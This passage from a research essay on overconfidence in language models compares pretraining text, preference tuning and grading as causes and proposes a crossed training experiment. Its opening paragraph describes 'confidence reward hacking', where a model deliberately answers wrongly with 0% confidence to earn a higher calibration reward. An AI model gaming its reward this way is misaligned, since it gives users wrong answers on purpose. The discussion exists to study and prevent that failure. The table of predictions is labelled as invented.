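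The relative weight of the two terms matters because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With equal weights, this earns a reward of 0, which is no better than an honest attempt. If the calibration term counts double, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so the deliberate error gets a higher reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can happen on practical datasets, and gives conditions that rule it out.

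*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration rewards under unusually tight control. Every run started from the same checkpoint, which had learned only the output format, and used the same algorithm and number of samples per question. In the paper's own method, the model states its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The method compares the first confidence with the share of sampled answers that are right, and the second with whether the answer just given is right. For a 7B model on mathematics problems, ECE was 52.5% lower than with the best method in which the model states its confidence only once.

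These experiments show that a reward can shape stated confidence, but they don't show what made it too high, because the calibration term would lower inflated confidence from any source. The most useful run for finding the cause is the one that rewards only correct answers. That reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so if stated confidence still rises during the run, a direct preference for confident statements can't be the reason.

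### Hedged and assertive pretraining text

Testing the pretraining-text account requires a different intervention, in which two models are trained on the same facts, worded assertively for one model and with hedges for the other. Literature searches found no experiment that does this and then measures calibration.

The closest match is *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities. The researchers built a synthetic corpus, SYNTH, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used it to train models with up to 13 billion parameters, without separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the question-answering part, they designed 20% of the examples to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a corpus in which every question has a confident answer would teach a model to always answer. The reasoning in the examples also uses special symbols to mark degrees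 of certainty.

The project shows that developers can build expressions of doubt into pretraining. But its controls are ordinary Wikipedia text and PDF documents, which differ from SYNTH in far more than hedging. In another comparison, the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the questions and answers. The TruthfulQA score fell by 9.1 points, but the reasoning had contained logical steps and checks as well as certainty symbols, so the loss of the symbols may not have caused the drop. The score also measures truthfulness, so it is weak evidence of whether confidence matched accuracy.

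Xia and colleagues traced stated confidence to individual training examples, but they estimated influence by comparing gradients rather than by changing the training. They checked whether training on a document would change the model in the same direction as training on the stated confidence.

This is a prediction about retraining, but they didn't retrain any model. They note that such estimates can be noisy and sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly. Their results were also nearly the same when they left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the method can't be used to identify which documents make a model output 95% instead of 60%. Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that expressions of doubt are associated with answers on question-answering websites is also a correlation.

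One controlled experiment shows that training text can damage calibration without any reward. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, gave extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of a small training corpus. Miscalibration rose considerably, while hallucinations fell by half in some cases. The experiment varied repetition, not wording, so it doesn't test whether imitating assertive text damages calibration. But because repetition can affect calibration, any comparison of hedged and assertive text has to state each fact equally often in both versions.

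### Grading that rewards guessing

A third possible cause is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, which comes from all-or-nothing grading with no credit for "I don't know". Its effect can look like that of human preferences, because developers use similar all-or-nothing rewards in post-training, so the model stops admitting ignorance at the same stage as preference fine-tuning. It can also look like an effect of pretraining text. If a developer adds exam questions with answers late in pretraining, or chooses data mixtures by benchmark score, the base model may already be inclined to guess.

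The three causes lead to different predictions. All-or-nothing grading penalizes abstention but ignores stated percentages, so a model that guesses and honestly states 30% scores as well as one that states 100%. The grading argument explains why models stop saying "I don't know" better than it explains inflated percentages. For token confidence, it leads to the same prediction as preference fine-tuning, because rewarding right answers pushes probability towards the most likely answer.

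Changing the grading would test this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. At a confidence of a, answering then has an expected score of

$$a-(1-a)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if a > t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so a model with 60% confidence expects −0.6 from answering and should abstain. They propose this for evaluations, but a researcher could use the same rule as a training reward. If two runs differ only in this rule and the model abstains more under the penalty, the grading is responsible for that difference.

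### The crossed design

An experiment that tests the two main accounts together has to vary both the training text and the reward. Two models are trained on assertive text and two on hedged text. All four then go through the same supervised fine-tuning. Finally, one model from each pair is trained with a standard reward and the other with a confidence-neutral one.

Removing confidence statements before scoring makes the reward neutral only for wording. A reward that favours one answer over another still concentrates token probability. A better neutral condition uses preference pairs in which both responses give the same answer with the same confidence and differ only in qualities such as clarity. A toy experiment by He and colleagues, in which DPO on format alone did no visible harm, suggests that this can work. The standard condition would use the same number of pairs on the same prompts,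 but with the usual differences in answer and tone. No condition should include all-or-nothing grading, and every run should stop after a fixed number of steps instead of at its best benchmark score.

The main outcome is confidence minus accuracy, measured separately for stated and token confidence. These invented values for stated confidence, in percentage points, show what each explanation predicts:

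| Pretraining text and reward | Pretraining-text account | Preference-tuning account | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, standard | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Assertive, neutral | 28 | 5 | 10 |
| Hedged, standard | 8 | 28 | 10 |
| Hedged, neutral | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Call the four results AS, AN, HS and HN, from top to bottom. The effects are

$$\text{text}=\tfrac12\bigl[(AS-HS)+(AN-HN)\bigr],\qquad \text{reward}=\tfrac12\bigl[(AS-AN)+(HS-HN)\bigr]$$

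and the interaction is (AS − AN) − (HS − HN). In the first column of results, the text effect is 22.5 points and the reward effect 2.5. In the second, they are 1.5 and 24.5. In the last, both are 12.5 and the interaction is 15, because either cause alone adds only 5 points but the two together add 25.

This kind of interaction is plausible because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* identifies this problem in calibration training, where a model that starts with a narrow range of confidence values rarely tries others. If a model states a confidence below 70% in one sample out of a thousand, a group of eight samples has a 0.8% chance of containing such a value. Assertive text could create the narrow range, and a biased reward could then push it higher.

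The interaction can also be negative. If either cause is enough to bring stated confidence close to 100%, the result might be 30 with both causes present, 28 with either one removed, and 5 with both removed. A researcher who tested each cause separately would see little change and might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

For token confidence, the preference-tuning account predicts the same pattern as in its column above. The pretraining-text account predicts that the text will have little effect, since both versions state the same facts equally often. The scores for token confidence and stated confidence may well disagree, because wording can change independently of token confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning that adds hedges without changing the model's distribution over the claims. If the text changes only stated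 confidence and the reward changes only token confidence, each account is right about a different quantity.

Hedging everywhere would make a model sound less certain without making it better at recognizing its errors. A third training text, with the same number of hedges attached to random facts, helps separate these effects. If the original hedged text and the randomly hedged text lower stated confidence equally but only the original raises AUROC, the model has learned when to hedge as well as how often.

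### A cheaper version

Pretraining several large models for this purpose would be expensive. A smaller experiment is to continue pretraining one open base model of about a billion parameters on invented biographies, mixed with ordinary text so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities.

By inventing facts, the researcher can set the right level of confidence in advance. For each person in one group, seven out of ten documents might give one birthplace and three another, and the researcher would make the majority birthplace correct for 70% of the group. A calibrated model should then have 70% confidence in the majority birthplace. The assertive version of the text reads "She was born in Lima", and the hedged version reads "She was probably born in Lima". Where all ten documents agree, neither version hedges. The researcher should adjust the surrounding text so that both versions have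 the same length.

The steps are:

1. Continue pretraining from the same checkpoint on each version, with three random seeds per version. This gives six models.
2. Measure stated confidence, token confidence and the frequency of hedges before any fine-tuning, using the same solved examples for every model.
3. Give all six models the same short supervised fine-tuning, with examples that mention neither the invented people nor any level of confidence.
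4. Train each model with DPO twice, once on standard pairs and once on neutral ones, and repeat the measurements on the resulting twelve models.
5. Test them on real questions as well, to see whether the effect extends beyond the invented facts.

All weights should be trainable, because Zhu and colleagues found that LoRA prevented much of the damage from fine-tuning. Multiple seeds are essential because the text and the reward vary between training runs, so asking more questions can't make up for having too few runs. If models in the same condition vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, three seeds per condition give a standard error of 2.3 points for the effect of text or reward and 4.6 for the interaction. That is precise enough to detect an interaction of 15 points but not one of 5.

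Finding an effect of the text would be informative even at this scale, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because the base model was already trained on so much assertive text that a little hedged text may not change its behavior. Repeating the experiment with two or three times as much text would show whether the effect is still growing. If it is, the next step is to train a small model from scratch on each version.
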